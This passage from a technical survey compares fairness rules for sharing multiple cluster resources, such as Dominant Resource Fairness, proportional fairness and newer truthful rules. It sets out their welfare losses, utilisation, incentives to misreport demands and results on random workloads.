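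Bei and colleagues suggest choosing the resource that is dominant for the most users. But the operator must choose without relying on the users' reports, because the proof of truthfulness assumes a fixed $g$. Consider one user with demands (0.99, 1, 0.01), two with (0.01, 1, 0.5) and three with (0.01, 0.01, 1). Resources 2 and 3 are each dominant for three users, and suppose the operator breaks ties in favour of resource 2. The first user then gets its guaranteed 1/6. If it instead reports (1, 0.99, 0.01), resource 2 appears dominant for only two users, so resource 3 becomes the special one. The first user holds the least of resource 3, so the rule raises its allocation first, and its true utility rises to about 0.66.

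## Other measures of efficiency and other kinds of task

Every bound of $m$ so far applies to welfare measured as the sum of dominant shares, which cannot exceed $m$. If an operator instead measures efficiency by the number of finished tasks or the amount of idle hardware, the limits on the losses are different.

### Counting finished tasks

In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, DRF finishes five tasks, and the largest possible total is 63/11. The allocation that reaches this total also has the largest sum of dominant shares. It exceeds DRF by 14.5% in tasks but only 9.1% in the sum of dominant shares, because user 1, who gains from the change, has a smaller dominant share per task.

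When the third user is added, whose tasks each need 1 CPU and 2 GB, the allocation with the largest sum of dominant shares gives this user nothing. The allocation that finishes the most tasks gives them all the CPUs and memory, because nine of their tasks fit exactly and nobody's tasks need less than one CPU.

| Three users | Sum of dominant shares | Finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare optimum | 1.455 | 9 |
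| Fair optimum | 1.303 | 6.88 |
| DRF | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Welfare optimum ÷ fair optimum | 1.116 | 1.308 |
| Fair optimum ÷ DRF | 1.086 | 1.043 |

DRF's allocation and the conditions SI and EF are the same in both columns. For these users, counting tasks increases the efficiency lost to fairness but brings DRF closer to the best fair allocation.

### A factor of n with a single resource

An SI rule lets every user finish at least $1/n$ of what that user could finish alone, so its ratio is at most $n$. Li and colleagues prove that DRF's worst ratio is exactly $n$, even with only one resource. Suppose nine users have tasks that each need $1/10$ of the CPUs, and a tenth user has tasks that each need $1/10{,}000$. Giving all the CPUs to the tenth user finishes 10,000 tasks. SI requires an equal split, which finishes 1,000 of the tenth user's tasks and one task for each of the other nine users. The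 ratio is about 9.91, and it approaches 10 as the tenth user's tasks get smaller.

EF has the same effect, since users of a single resource envy anyone who holds more of it. SP does too if users also report the size of their tasks. A user's preferences between bundles depend on the proportions in which it needs the resources, not on the size of its tasks. Under a truthful rule, the amount it gets cannot depend on the task size it reports, or it would report whichever size brought more. With one resource, some user gets at most $1/n$ of it. If that user's tasks had been tiny, it would have received the same share, and the rest of the resource would have added almost nothing to the task count.

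Each of SI, EF and SP can therefore reduce efficiency by a factor of $n$, even when there is no conflict over proportions. This result is analogous to the theorem of Parkes and colleagues, with $n$ in place of $m$. Li and colleagues describe how a user can manipulate a rule that counts tasks. The user reports its true proportions but claims that its tasks are much smaller than they are, so the rule gives it more resources.

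Li and colleagues also state that DRF's ratio is unbounded, but their result is for users with unequal entitlements. In their general model, users contribute different fractions of the resources, and SI entitles each user to what it contributed. Suppose user 1 contributes $1/K$ of a single resource and user 2 contributes the rest, and each user's tasks need exactly as much as that user contributed. Each user then finishes one task, while user 1 could finish $K$ tasks with the whole resource. The ratio is $K/2$, which grows without limit as $K$ increases. In general, a user who contributes a fraction $w$ of every resource gets at least a fraction $w$ of the tasks it could run alone, so the ratio is at most 1 divided by the smallest contribution, which is $n$ when contributions are equal.

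Both users finish one task in this example, but DRF does not aim to equalise task counts. A rule that equalised them would violate SI and could lose far more, even with equal contributions. For the ten users above, it would finish about 1.1 tasks each, or 11 in total, compared with 1,009 under DRF. Li and colleagues consider a rule that equalises the sum of each user's shares of all resources instead of the largest share. This rule also violates SI, and its ratio can reach $1+(n-1)m$, which is 19 for ten users and two resources.

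With one resource, SI permits only the equal split, so it accounts for every task lost under DRF. With two resources, DRF can also fall far short of the best fair allocation. Li and colleagues prove that its worst-case ratio against the best allocation satisfying SI, EF and PO is between $n-1$ and $n$. In their example, $n-1$ users need almost only CPU, and one user with tiny tasks needs almost only memory. DRF gives that user about $1/(n-1)$ of the memory, while another fair allocation can give it nearly all.

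The exact value is $n-1+1/n$. To see this, let $b$ be one user's normalised demand for the busiest resource and $c$ the sum of the other users' demands for it. DRF gives everyone a dominant share of $1/(c+b)$. SI reserves $c/n$ of the busiest resource for the others, so no SI allocation can raise this user's share by more than the factor

$$(c+b)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{1-c/n}{b}\right).$$

This factor is largest at $c=n-1$ and $b=1/n$, where it equals $n-1+1/n$. Since the limit applies to every user separately, it also applies to the total number of tasks, whatever the task sizes. The example reaches this limit if the memory user's demand for CPU is changed to $1/n$. With ten users, DRF can therefore finish as little as 1/9.1 of the number of tasks that a fair allocation can. When efficiency is measured in dominant shares, DRF's fair-ratio with two resources never exceeds 2.

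### Utilisation

Cloud providers also want to keep their hardware busy. Li and colleagues, and later Bei and colleagues, define *utilisation* as the used fraction of the least-used resource. This measure depends only on how much of each resource is in use, so it doesn't require comparing users' utilities.

Utilisation can rank losses very differently from welfare. With two specialists and 98 generalists, DRF uses all of both resources but produces only half of the possible welfare. With the 90 CPU users and 10 memory users, DRF's utilisation is 0.11 because it leaves most of the memory idle, while a fair allocation can reach at least 0.99.

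Li and colleagues show that DRF's worst ratio against the highest possible utilisation is $n$. DRF gives every user at least $1/n$ of what any other allocation could give it, so it uses at least $1/n$ as much of each resource. The ratio approaches $n$ when one user is a generalist and the others need almost only CPU. Giving the generalist everything would use all the memory, but DRF uses about $1/n$ of it. SI alone causes this loss, because it leaves the generalist with only $1/n$ of the CPUs.

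For two resources, Bei and colleagues compare utilisation with that of the best allocation satisfying SI and EF. The fair-ratios again depend on the minority share α:

| Rule | Fair-ratio for utilisation | α = 0.1 | α = 1/3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF | $1/\alpha$ | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| UNB | $1/(1-\alpha)$ | 1.11 | 1.5 | 2 |
| BAL | $2/(1+\alpha)$ | 1.82 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

Under DRF, SI ensures that the minority holds at least α of its dominant resource, but DRF may leave the rest of that resource idle. The population that gave DRF its fair-ratio of $2-\alpha$ for welfare also gives this bound.

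UNB increases only the minority's allocations, so it can leave some of the majority's resource idle, but the majority already holds $1-\alpha$ of that resource. If the majority's resource is used up, every user holds exactly $1/n$ of it. Moving some of it to users who need more of the other resource would then create envy, so no fair allocation has higher utilisation.

BAL raises both groups' allocations in proportion to what is left after the guaranteed shares. It achieves at least half of the improvement that a fair allocation could make in the less-used resource. That improvement is at most $1-\alpha$, so BAL's utilisation is at least $(1+\alpha)/2$ of the fair maximum. The truthful version, BAL\*, has almost the same bound when there are many users. Using UNB for α up to about 1/3 and BAL\* for larger α gives a truthful rule with a worst-case ratio of about 3/2.

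Li and colleagues conjectured that DRF was the best rule for utilisation among those with SI, EF, PO and a group version of truthfulness. UNB is a counterexample with two resources. Its worst ratio is 2, while DRF's grows without bound as α approaches zero. The proof that UNB is truthful also shows that no group can lie in a way that benefits every liar.

CRB, Lou and Luo's rule that comes within $1/n$ of the fair optimum for welfare, does even better. Suppose resource 1 runs out. If CRB has raised the users who mainly need resource 1, its balance condition ensures that at most $1/n$ of resource 2 is idle. If it has not raised them, everyone holds exactly $1/n$ of resource 1, and no fair allocation has higher utilisation, for the same reason as under UNB. The same argument applies if resource 2 runs out. CRB's fair-ratio for utilisation is therefore at most $n/(n-1)$, or about 1.01 for 100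 users.

Bei and colleagues prove that, with three or more resources, no finite bound on the fair-ratio for utilisation holds for every number of users when a rule must satisfy SI, EF, PO and SP. Their three-resource example has a majority of users who need CPU and bandwidth equally but almost no memory, and a small group who mainly need memory. One user in the small group has very low demands for CPU and bandwidth, so a fair allocation can use this user to fill the memory while the majority uses nearly all the CPU and bandwidth.

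As in the proofs for welfare, a truthful rule must give some of these light users very little. When such a user is present, most of the memory stays idle.

This reduces the sum of dominant shares by only a factor of about 2, because the majority still produces about one unit of welfare. Utilisation depends only on the memory, where nothing offsets the loss, so the fraction of memory used tends to 0 as the population grows. Under the best fair allocation, it tends to 1.

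With $n$ users, the ratio is still at most $n$, and it can grow very slowly as $n$ increases. For four resources, about 45,000 users are enough for the proof to guarantee a factor of 2, but for three resources, the numbers chosen in the proof require more than $10^{21}$ users.

### Users with a limited amount of work

The standard model assumes that users always want more. Li and colleagues also study users who have a limited number of tasks. Suppose a cluster has 18 CPUs and 36 GB, twice the size of the usual example, and user 1 has five tasks while user 2 has three. Both users can run all their tasks, with dominant shares of 5/9 and 1/2, and some of each resource stays idle. An allocation can therefore be Pareto optimal without using up any resource.

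The bounds still hold with task limits. Under DRF, every user either finishes its work or gets at least $1/n$ of what it could run alone, so DRF still finishes at least $1/n$ of the largest possible number of tasks. When welfare is measured in dominant shares, the factor of $m$ also holds, because either everyone finishes or some resource runs out and welfare is at least 1.

DRF can lose much less welfare when there is a limit on how much each user can use. If each of the 98 generalists can use only 1/1,000 of the cluster, together they take 0.098 of each resource and leave the rest to the two specialists, so welfare is 1.902. The optimum is 2, so the ratio of optimal welfare to DRF's welfare falls from 1.98 to 1.05.

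A user who finishes also frees resources for the others, which matters if users care about when their work is done. *Fair and Efficient Allocations with Limited Demands* (Narayana and Kash, 2021) studies users who each have a fixed amount of work and want to finish it as early as possible. Its rule runs DRF until a user finishes, then reruns it for the remaining users. This rule still satisfies SI, EF and SP but is no longer Pareto optimal. It guarantees only that no other schedule would let every user finish sooner.

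They illustrate the problem with two users whose demands are (1, 1/2) and (1/4, 1), each with one unit of work. Under DRF, both have a dominant share of 2/3 and finish at time 3/2. If their shares are instead 6/7 and 4/7, user 1 finishes at time 7/6, when user 2 still has a third of its work left. User 2 then has the cluster to itself and still finishes at time 3/2. The sum of the completion times falls from 3 to 8/3 without delaying user 2, whereas in the standard model user 1's gain would have made user 2 worse off.

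With a single resource, finishing the shortest jobs first minimises the average completion time. If $n$ users have equal work, DRF finishes all of them at time $n$, while running them one after another finishes them at times $1, 2, \dots, n$. DRF's average is $2n/(n+1)$ times as long, which is the worst possible ratio with one resource and is always below 2.

Fairness causes none of that loss if EF only has to hold in expectation. Running the shortest jobs first satisfies SI, and Narayana and Kash show that it is envy-free in expectation when equal jobs are ordered at random. The price of fairness is then 1 when efficiency is measured by completion times, although it can reach $n$ when it is measured by the number of finished tasks. The two measures differ because a user with little work soon leaves, while a user with endless tiny tasks never stops competing with the others.

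With several resources, some users' tasks should run together and others one after another. Narayana and Kash propose choosing the schedule with the smallest product of completion times. In the two-user example, the completion times are 7/6 and 3/2. Their rule satisfies sharing incentives and Pareto optimality but is not strategyproof, and with three users it can also violate envy-freeness.

Suppose three users have demands (1, 1), (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The first two have one unit of work each, and the third has more than two. The rule runs user 1 alone, then users 2 and 3 together. User 2 finishes at about time 2 and envies user 1, who had the same amount of work and finished at time 1. Running users 2 and 3 together first would slow user 2 slightly and make user 1 wait longer, so the product would be larger.

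### Tasks that cannot be split

The optimum of 63/11 tasks in the 9-CPU cluster includes parts of tasks. If only whole tasks count, no allocation can finish more than five, so DRF loses nothing. In other cases, counting only whole tasks creates a loss where there was none. Parkes and colleagues consider a single resource and two users whose tasks need 1/10 and 2/5 of it. DRF gives each user half, enough for five tasks and one task. Moving the unused tenth from user 2 to user 1 would allow a sixth task at no cost to user 2, so DRF is no longer Pareto optimal.

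No other rule can restore all four properties, because EF and PO conflict. If two users each have tasks that need the whole cluster, a Pareto optimal allocation serves one of them, and the other envies that user. Only an allocation that runs no task is envy-free. The price of EF is then infinite, whereas for divisible tasks it never exceeds $m$ when welfare is the sum of dominant shares.

Parkes and colleagues therefore weaken EF to *envy-freeness up to one bundle* (EF1). It allows a user to envy another's bundle, but only if the envy would disappear after removing enough resources for one of the envious user's own tasks. EF1 is compatible with PO, but truthfulness remains out of reach:

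- **PO, SI and SP:** Suppose two users have tasks that each need slightly more than half of a resource. A PO rule runs one task. If the other user claims to need exactly half, SI entitles it to run a task, and only by giving it the whole resource can the rule also satisfy PO. The liar can then run its real task.
- **PO, EF1 and SP:** Suppose both users' tasks need a third of the resource. One user runs two tasks and the other runs one. If the second user claims to need only a sixth per task, PO and EF1 require the rule to give it two thirds of the resource, enough for two real tasks.

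These conflicts undermine the earlier comparisons, because the fair optimum under SI and EF may have zero welfare and no rule meets the conditions in the definition of the price of strategyproofness. A comparison would need a weaker benchmark, such as the best allocation with SI and EF1, and a rule that gives up either truthfulness or PO.

Parkes and colleagues drop the requirement of truthfulness. Their rule, SequentialMinMax, allocates one bundle at a time, each with enough resources for one task. It chooses who gets each bundle so that the largest dominant share in the cluster stays as small as possible. The resulting allocation is Pareto optimal (PO), satisfies sharing incentives (SI) and is envy-free up to one bundle (EF1).

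The divisible model remains a good approximation when tasks are small. If DRF's allocation is rounded down to whole tasks, each user loses less than one task. With 100 users, and with each task taking 1/10,000 of its user's dominant resource, the total welfare loss is below 0.01, which is less than 1% of DRF's welfare.

### Users who arrive over time

An operator may also have to allocate resources before knowing who will arrive later. Parkes and colleagues note that SequentialMinMax can run continuously as users come and go, but their analysis does not measure total welfare. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) bounds the welfare loss in a different model, motivated by assigning refugee families to host communities. Users arrive in batches, and the operator assigns each user to at most one facility. Each assignment produces value and uses some of a shared stock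 of resources.

Their fairness condition requires similar users to have similar expected outcomes. For any two users in the same batch, the difference in expected value, multiplied by a strictness parameter $\gamma$, must not exceed a given measure of how different the users are. For example, if two nearly identical families arrive together when only one place remains in a city with many jobs, a lottery can give them similar chances even though their final outcomes differ.

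If the operator knows all arrivals in advance and $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, the best fair allocation produces at least a fraction $c/\gamma$ of the welfare possible without the fairness condition, where $c$ is a positive constant. The price of fairness therefore grows at most in proportion to $\gamma$.

Allocating resources without knowing the future adds a separate loss. En and colleagues give a rule that learns how scarce each resource is as batches arrive. Over $T$ batches of constant size, its expected shortfall from the fair benchmark grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. If total welfare grows in proportion to $T$, increasing the number of batches a hundredfold reduces the bound on the relative loss by a factor of ten.

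These bounds do not apply to DRF, since the model has neither fixed-proportion utilities nor the conditions SI and EF. The fairness condition is also weaker over time than within a batch, because it does not protect a family that arrives a week after an identical one and finds the best places gone.

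## Fairness rules between equal shares and maximum welfare

DRF equalises dominant shares even when this wastes resources, while the welfare optimum can leave some users with nothing. Several rules fall between the two, but under most of them users can sometimes gain by misreporting their demands.

### Proportional fairness and equal budgets

Proportional fairness (PF) maximises the product of users' utilities, so halving one user's dominant share is acceptable only if the product of the other users' shares at least doubles. The allocation does not depend on the units of utility, because counting a user's tasks instead of its dominant share multiplies the product for every allocation by the same constant.

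At the largest product, each resource $r$ has a price $p_r\ge 0$ such that

$$x_i=\frac{1}{\sum_r p_r d_{ir}},$$

and the price is zero if the resource does not run out. Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness*, show that the prices add up to $n$. The formula describes a market in which every user has a budget of 1 and spends all of it. Since $1/n$ of every resource also costs exactly 1, this is the market that Ghodsi and colleagues compared with DRF, where users start with an equal split and trade.

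In the cluster with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, the price is 1.8 for all the CPUs and 0.2 for all the memory. A unit of dominant share costs user 1 $0.9+0.2=1.1$ and user 2 $1.8+0.2/6=11/6$. With a budget of 1 each, they buy shares of 10/11 and 6/11, which use up both resources. PF reaches the welfare optimum of 16/11, while DRF produces 4/3. When the third user, who needs both resources equally, joins, the prices become 2.7 and 0.3. That user pays 3 per unit and gets 1/3, and total welfare is 43/33, the fair optimum.

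Proportional fairness satisfies the sharing incentive, meaning that each user does at least as well as under an equal split, because every user can afford that split. It is envy-free because all budgets are equal, so a user who preferred someone else's bundle could have bought it. It is Pareto optimal because it maximizes the product of users' utilities, and making one user better off at nobody's expense would raise that product. But it is not strategy-proof, because a user's report affects the prices, so a user can sometimes gain by misreporting.

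### What PF gains over DRF

Measured in dominant shares, PF never produces less welfare than DRF, whatever the number of resources. PF maximises the geometric mean of the dominant shares, so that mean is at least as high under PF as under DRF. Under DRF all the shares are equal, so their geometric mean equals their average. Since an average is never below the geometric mean, the average share under PF is at least as high as under DRF.

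This argument does not extend to the number of finished tasks. Suppose user 2's tasks in the 9-CPU cluster were a tenth of their size. Neither rule's allocation would change, but DRF would finish 23 tasks and PF only about 20.5, because PF gives user 2 fewer resources. In *Efficiency comparison between proportional fairness and dominant resource fairness*, Jin and Hayashi (2016) prove that PF wastes less capacity than DRF when there are two resources, but they also give examples in which PF has lower throughput.

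The result on waste follows from how each rule divides the CPUs. PF can leave memory idle only if memory has a price of zero, and then every user holds $1/n$ of the CPUs. With the same users, DRF also leaves memory idle, but it gives those who mainly need memory a smaller share of the CPUs than the others, which limits how much memory they can use.

Bonald and Roberts extend the comparison to jobs that arrive at random and leave when they finish. They assume Poisson arrivals, exponentially distributed job sizes and divisible resources. PF and DRF can sustain the same traffic, but jobs may run at different speeds under each. Suppose some jobs have CPU and memory demands of (1, 1/10), others have (1/10, 1), and the CPUs are busier than the memory. As the CPUs approach full load, PF gives every job about the same amount of CPU, so the memory jobs run about ten times as fast as the CPU jobs.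 DRF holds both kinds to about the same speed. PF therefore speeds up the memory jobs with almost no loss to the CPU jobs.

### Two families with an adjustable parameter

Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-Resource Allocation*, developed two families of rules that let an operator choose how much equality to trade for efficiency. In *Fairness on Dominant Shares* (FDS), $z_i$ is user $i$'s dominant share. In *Generalized Fairness on Jobs* (GFJ), it is the number of jobs the user finishes. Both families choose the allocation that maximises

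$$\operatorname{sgn}(1-\beta)\left[\sum_i\left(\frac{z_i}{\sum_k z_k}\right)^{1-\beta}\right]^{1/\beta}\left(\sum_i z_i\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The factor in square brackets depends only on how the users divide the total, and the last factor depends only on the total. For $\beta>0$, the function always prefers a Pareto improvement if and only if $|\lambda|\ge|1-\beta|/\beta$. With $\lambda=(1-\beta)/\beta$, which the rest of this section assumes, the rule is equivalent to maximising

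$$\sum_i\frac{z_i^{1-\beta}}{1-\beta}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches 0, the objective becomes the total. As $\beta$ approaches 1, both families become PF. As $\beta$ grows without limit, FDS becomes DRF, and GFJ gives all users the same number of jobs if they all need some of the same scarce resource.

Joe-Wong and colleagues illustrate the families with a cluster of 6 GB and 4 CPUs. Each of user 1's jobs needs 2 GB and 3 CPUs, and each of user 2's needs 2 GB and 1 CPU. Memory limits the total to three jobs, but the users complete about 2.47 under DRF.

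| β | User 1's jobs under FDS | User 2's jobs under FDS | Total under FDS | Total under GFJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 2.29 | 2.86 | 3 |
| 1 (PF) | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.86 | 2.57 | 2.31 |
| No limit | 0.76 | 1.71 | 2.47 | 2 |

At $\beta=0.5$, FDS gives user 1 a dominant share of 3/7, less than the 1/2 that SI requires. Joe-Wong and colleagues prove that FDS always satisfies SI and EF when $\beta>1$, but violates them for some users at every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. PF, the boundary case $\beta=1$, satisfies both.

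The proof for SI again uses prices. Under FDS, user $i$'s cost per unit of dominant share is $x_i^{-\beta}$, which cannot exceed the sum of all prices, $\sum_j x_j^{1-\beta}$. If $x$ is the smallest dominant share and $\beta\ge1$, that sum is at most $nx^{1-\beta}$. Therefore $x^{-\beta}\le nx^{1-\beta}$, which gives $x\ge 1/n$.

GFJ has no such threshold. At $\beta=2$ in the example, it gives user 2 a dominant share of only 0.49. Bonald and Roberts consider rules that apply the same smooth, concave function to each user's job count and maximise the sum. They prove that PF is the only such rule that always splits a single resource equally. PF is therefore the only member of GFJ that always satisfies SI.

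If only one resource runs out, raising $\beta$ lowers efficiency, the total of the $z_i$, unless every user needs the same amount of that resource per unit of $z_i$. A low $\beta$ favours the users who need less of it, and a higher $\beta$ reduces their advantage. If two resources run out and there are only two users, the allocation may not change. In the 9-CPU cluster, FDS stays at the welfare optimum for every $\beta$ up to about 1.36. Above that, total welfare falls towards 4/3.

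With more users and resources, raising $\beta$ can increase efficiency over some range. Joe-Wong and colleagues give an exact condition for this, based on determinants, with efficiency measured in jobs. For example, in the cluster where user 2's tasks are a tenth of their original size, moving from PF to DRF raises the number of finished tasks from 20.5 to 23. Under FDS, however, the sum of dominant shares is never lower than under DRF, because the argument about averages applies to every $\beta>0$.

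If all users need the resources in the same proportions, the problem reduces to dividing a single resource. FDS then gives everyone a dominant share of $1/n$ for every $\beta$, so there is no tradeoff between fairness and total welfare.

The trade-off can also disappear when users differ. Joe-Wong and colleagues consider the case where as many resources run out at the welfare optimum as there are users. They show that the optimum then gives users equal dominant shares exactly when the users' normalised demands put the same load on every resource. The 9-CPU cluster meets this condition if it has $6\sqrt3$ GB of memory (about 10.4 GB) instead of 18 GB, and DRF then loses no welfare. If fewer resources run out than there are users and the optimum is unique, the optimum gives at least one user nothing.

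Their result for large populations assumes that each job's need for each resource is an independent, uniform draw between zero and a fixed fraction $\nu$ of the supply. As the number of users grows, every dominant share under DRF approaches

$$\frac1n\cdot\frac{2m}{m+1}.$$

Total welfare under DRF tends to 4/3 with two resources and 3/2 with three. A large enough population contains, for each of the $m$ resources, a user who needs almost nothing else, so the maximum welfare tends to $m$ and its ratio to DRF's welfare tends to $(m+1)/2$. Equalising job counts instead gives each user about $2/(\nu n)$ jobs, regardless of the number of resources.

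Joe-Wong and colleagues studied which trade-offs people prefer by asking participants, mostly from two universities, to rank possible allocations between two data-centre clients. The 110 complete responses fell mainly into two groups of about equal size, one favouring efficiency and the other equality. Generalized Fairness on Jobs (GFJ) fitted the rankings better than Fairness on Dominant Shares (FDS), which suggests that participants compared numbers of jobs and paid less attention to the resources each job used. An allocation that looks fair to people who judge this way may violate the sharing incentive (SI) property.

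### Bottlenecks and second resources

Bottleneck-based fairness, which Dolev and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that no user have a justified complaint. With equal entitlements and unlimited work, a user has no justified complaint if it holds at least $1/n$ of some resource that has run out. Under DRF, user 1 in the 9-CPU cluster has a justified complaint because it holds just a third of the CPUs, the only resource that has run out. Under PF, no user has a justified complaint, because each user spends its whole budget, which it could not do with less than $1/n$ of every resource that has a positive price.

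The condition implies sharing incentives (SI) but not envy-freeness (EF). Suppose two users need almost only CPU and hold 1/3 and 1/2 of the CPUs, while a third user holds the remaining 1/6 and nearly all the memory. No user has a justified complaint, but the first envies the second's larger share of the CPUs.

Every rule that meets the condition also fails to be strategy-proof (SP). If two users have demands (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2), the only allocation without justified complaints gives each a dominant share of 2/3. If user 1 instead reports (2/3, 1), the only such allocation raises user 1's share to 3/4 and lowers user 2's to 1/2, so user 1 gains by lying.

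Jiang and Wu, in *Multi-resource Allocation in Cloud Data Centers*, also consider each user's second most important resource. Their rule equalises users' *2-dominant shares*. A user's 2-dominant share is the product of the two largest fractions of supply that a task needs, multiplied by the user's number of tasks.

In the paper's example, the cluster has 200 units each of bandwidth, memory and CPU. Each of user 1's tasks needs 40, 8 and 8 units, and each of user 2's needs 8, 5 and 1. The products per task are 1/125 and 1/1000, so user 2 gets eight tasks for each of user 1's. Together they finish about 17.3 tasks under the rule, compared with 15 under DRF. But bandwidth is the dominant resource for both users and runs out under both rules, so the sum of dominant shares stays at 1. User 1's dominant share falls from 0.5 to 0.38, which violates SI.

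Jiang and Wu prove that the rule satisfies PO, and that it satisfies EF when no user has larger demands than another in both of the dimensions that count. Their theorem on truthfulness covers only users who overstate a demand. A user can still gain by presenting its work as smaller tasks. If user 1 splits each task in half, the product for each half-task is a quarter of the original, and the rule gives user 1 enough for about 2.8 of the original tasks instead of 1.9. Splitting tasks doesn't help a user under DRF or PF, because they depend only on the proportions of a user's needs.

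### What users can gain by lying

Bonald and Roberts use the two users with demands (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2) to show that PF is not truthful. User 1 gains by reporting (2/3, 1), but a larger exaggeration, (1, 1), lowers its share to 1/2. If user 2 has demands (1, 1/3), even reporting (2/3, 1) lowers user 1's share from 4/5 to 3/4. A user therefore has to know the other users' demands to be sure that a false report will increase its share.

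Users can gain from the same kind of lie under the rest of the FDS family, for every finite $\beta$. With the original pair of users and $\beta=2$, user 1 can raise its share from 0.667 to at most 0.719 by overstating its CPU needs, compared with 0.75 under PF. The incentive to lie disappears only in the limit as $\beta \to \infty$, where the rule becomes DRF.

Under PF, a liar can never double its utility, as Chen, Deng and Zhang, in *How Profitable are Strategic Behaviors in a Market*, prove for markets with any number of users and resources. A lie cannot push the other users below their guaranteed dominant shares of $1/n$, so the liar can get at most what remains:

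$$u_i'\le\min_r\frac{1-\frac1n\sum_{k\ne i}d_{kr}}{d_{ir}}.$$

Chen and colleagues show that a user can reach this limit whenever the others all have the same dominant resource. In the 9-CPU cluster, user 2 reaches it by claiming that each task needs 4 GB instead of 1 GB. Its share rises from 6/11 to 3/4, while user 1's falls from 10/11 to 1/2. Total welfare is then 5/4, less than the 4/3 that DRF produces. User 1's best lie would raise its own share only from 10/11 to 11/12.

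Even with equal budgets, a user can nearly double its share under PF by lying about its demands. In one example, 99 users have demands (0.99, 1) and one user needs almost only CPU. The CPU user gets 1/100 of the CPUs if it is truthful, but almost 2/100 if it claims to need about half as much memory as CPU. Total welfare falls only from 1.01 to 1.0099, because the liar takes just a little from each of the others.

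### Whether truthfulness is worth its cost

Bonald and Roberts argue that strategyproofness matters little in a cluster where jobs constantly arrive and finish. They consider one permanent job with demands (1, 1/10) that competes with a changing number of jobs with demands (1/10, 1). The permanent job's best lie is to claim a memory demand of 0.53 against one competitor, 0.36 against two and 0.18 against five, instead of its true 1/10. Keeping any one of these claims fixed as competitors came and went did not improve the job's average speed.

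This is good evidence that a simple, permanent lie doesn't benefit the user who tells it. It is weaker evidence about users who can watch the queue and adjust their reports, or about a few departments that share a cluster for years and learn each other's needs. Ghodsi and colleagues also describe users who ran useless loops to meet a utilisation target, which shows that people will waste resources when a rule rewards it.

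Bonald and Roberts compared PF with DRF, then the leading truthful rule. Lou and Luo's later rule, Corrected Resource Balancing (CRB), is also truthful and comes within $1/n$ of the fair optimum for two resources, so PF should now be compared with CRB too. The next table gives total welfare when users report honestly. Its last population has 50 users who need almost only CPU, 49 with demands (1/2, 1), and one who needs almost only memory.

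| Users | DRF | PF | CRB | Fair optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three users with demands (1, 2/5), (1, 1/5), (1/5, 1) | 1.364 | 1.599 | 1.578 | 1.611 |
| 90 CPU users, 10 memory users | 1.011 | 1.896 | 1.893 | 1.897 |
| 60 majority users, 40 minority users | 1.016 | 1.402 | 1.404 | 1.408 |
| 50 CPU users, 49 mixed users, one memory user | 1.342 | 1.553 | 1.755 | 1.755 |

PF comes close to the fair optimum in the first three cases but not in the last. In that case, the fair optimum limits the 49 mixed users to 1/100 each, which leaves half the memory for the specialist and frees CPU for the 50 CPU users. PF gives the mixed users almost twice as much, because a given percentage loss for each of them counts 49 times in the product. As the two large groups grow in proportion, with still only one memory specialist, the fair optimum's welfare tends to 7/6 of PF's. With two resources, an operator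 therefore has little reason to give up truthfulness to raise total welfare.

With three or more resources, no truthful SI rule has a better fair-ratio than $m$. PF gives up SP but has no better guarantee with three resources. In the proof for truthful rules, most of the 10,000 users need almost only CPU. If the light memory user and the light bandwidth user each need 1/200 of the CPUs to use all of their main resource, the fair optimum is above 2.9.

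Under PF, competition among the majority raises the CPU price to at least 9,799. A full unit of dominant share then costs each light user at least 49, so a budget of 1 buys a share of about 0.02. Total welfare is below 1.1, and as the population grows, the ratio tends to 3, the worst possible for any SI rule. PF may still do much better than DRF when demands are less extreme, but that advantage depends on the workload and on users reporting honestly.

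## Losses measured on random and real workloads

The populations used to prove the worst-case bounds usually combine many near-identical users with a few exceptional ones. Lou and Luo also tested the rules for two resources on random demands and on demands from Google's clusters, following a design that Bei and colleagues used to compare DRF, UNB and BAL*. For each setting, both teams generated 1,000 populations, compared the fair optimum with the welfare each rule produced, and averaged the results. The figures therefore exclude welfare lost because of SI and EF themselves.

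### Random demands

The first experiment has 100 users and varies the minority share α from 0.05 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. Lou and Luo draw each user's demand for the non-dominant resource uniformly at random from 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99.

CRB's average ratio stays below 1.003 at every α, compared with a guarantee of 1.01 for 100 users. Among the other rules, UNB comes closest to the fair optimum for α up to 0.15, ASF2 from 0.2 to 0.35, and BAL* from 0.4 upwards. In Bei and colleagues' experiment, BAL* beats DRF at every α, and UNB beats it at every α except 0.45 and 0.5. From α = 0.2 upwards, DRF and BAL* get closer to the fair optimum as α rises, while UNB gets further from it.

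Most of this pattern also follows from a calculation for very large populations with the same distribution of demands. The table gives the fair optimum divided by each rule's welfare, with DRF's worst case for comparison.

| Rule | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF, worst case | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| DRF, random demands | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
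| UNB, random demands | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| BAL*, random demands | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| ASF2, random demands | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

With 100 users the results are noisier, especially at α = 0.1, where the minority has only ten members. In the large-population calculation, UNB and BAL* do equally well at an α of about 0.2, but Bei and colleagues found that this happens near 0.25, probably because a minority of 20 or 25 users often includes nobody whose non-dominant demand is close to 0.01. BAL* needs such users to turn a little of the majority's resource into a lot of welfare, while UNB usually uses up the minority's resource with or without them.

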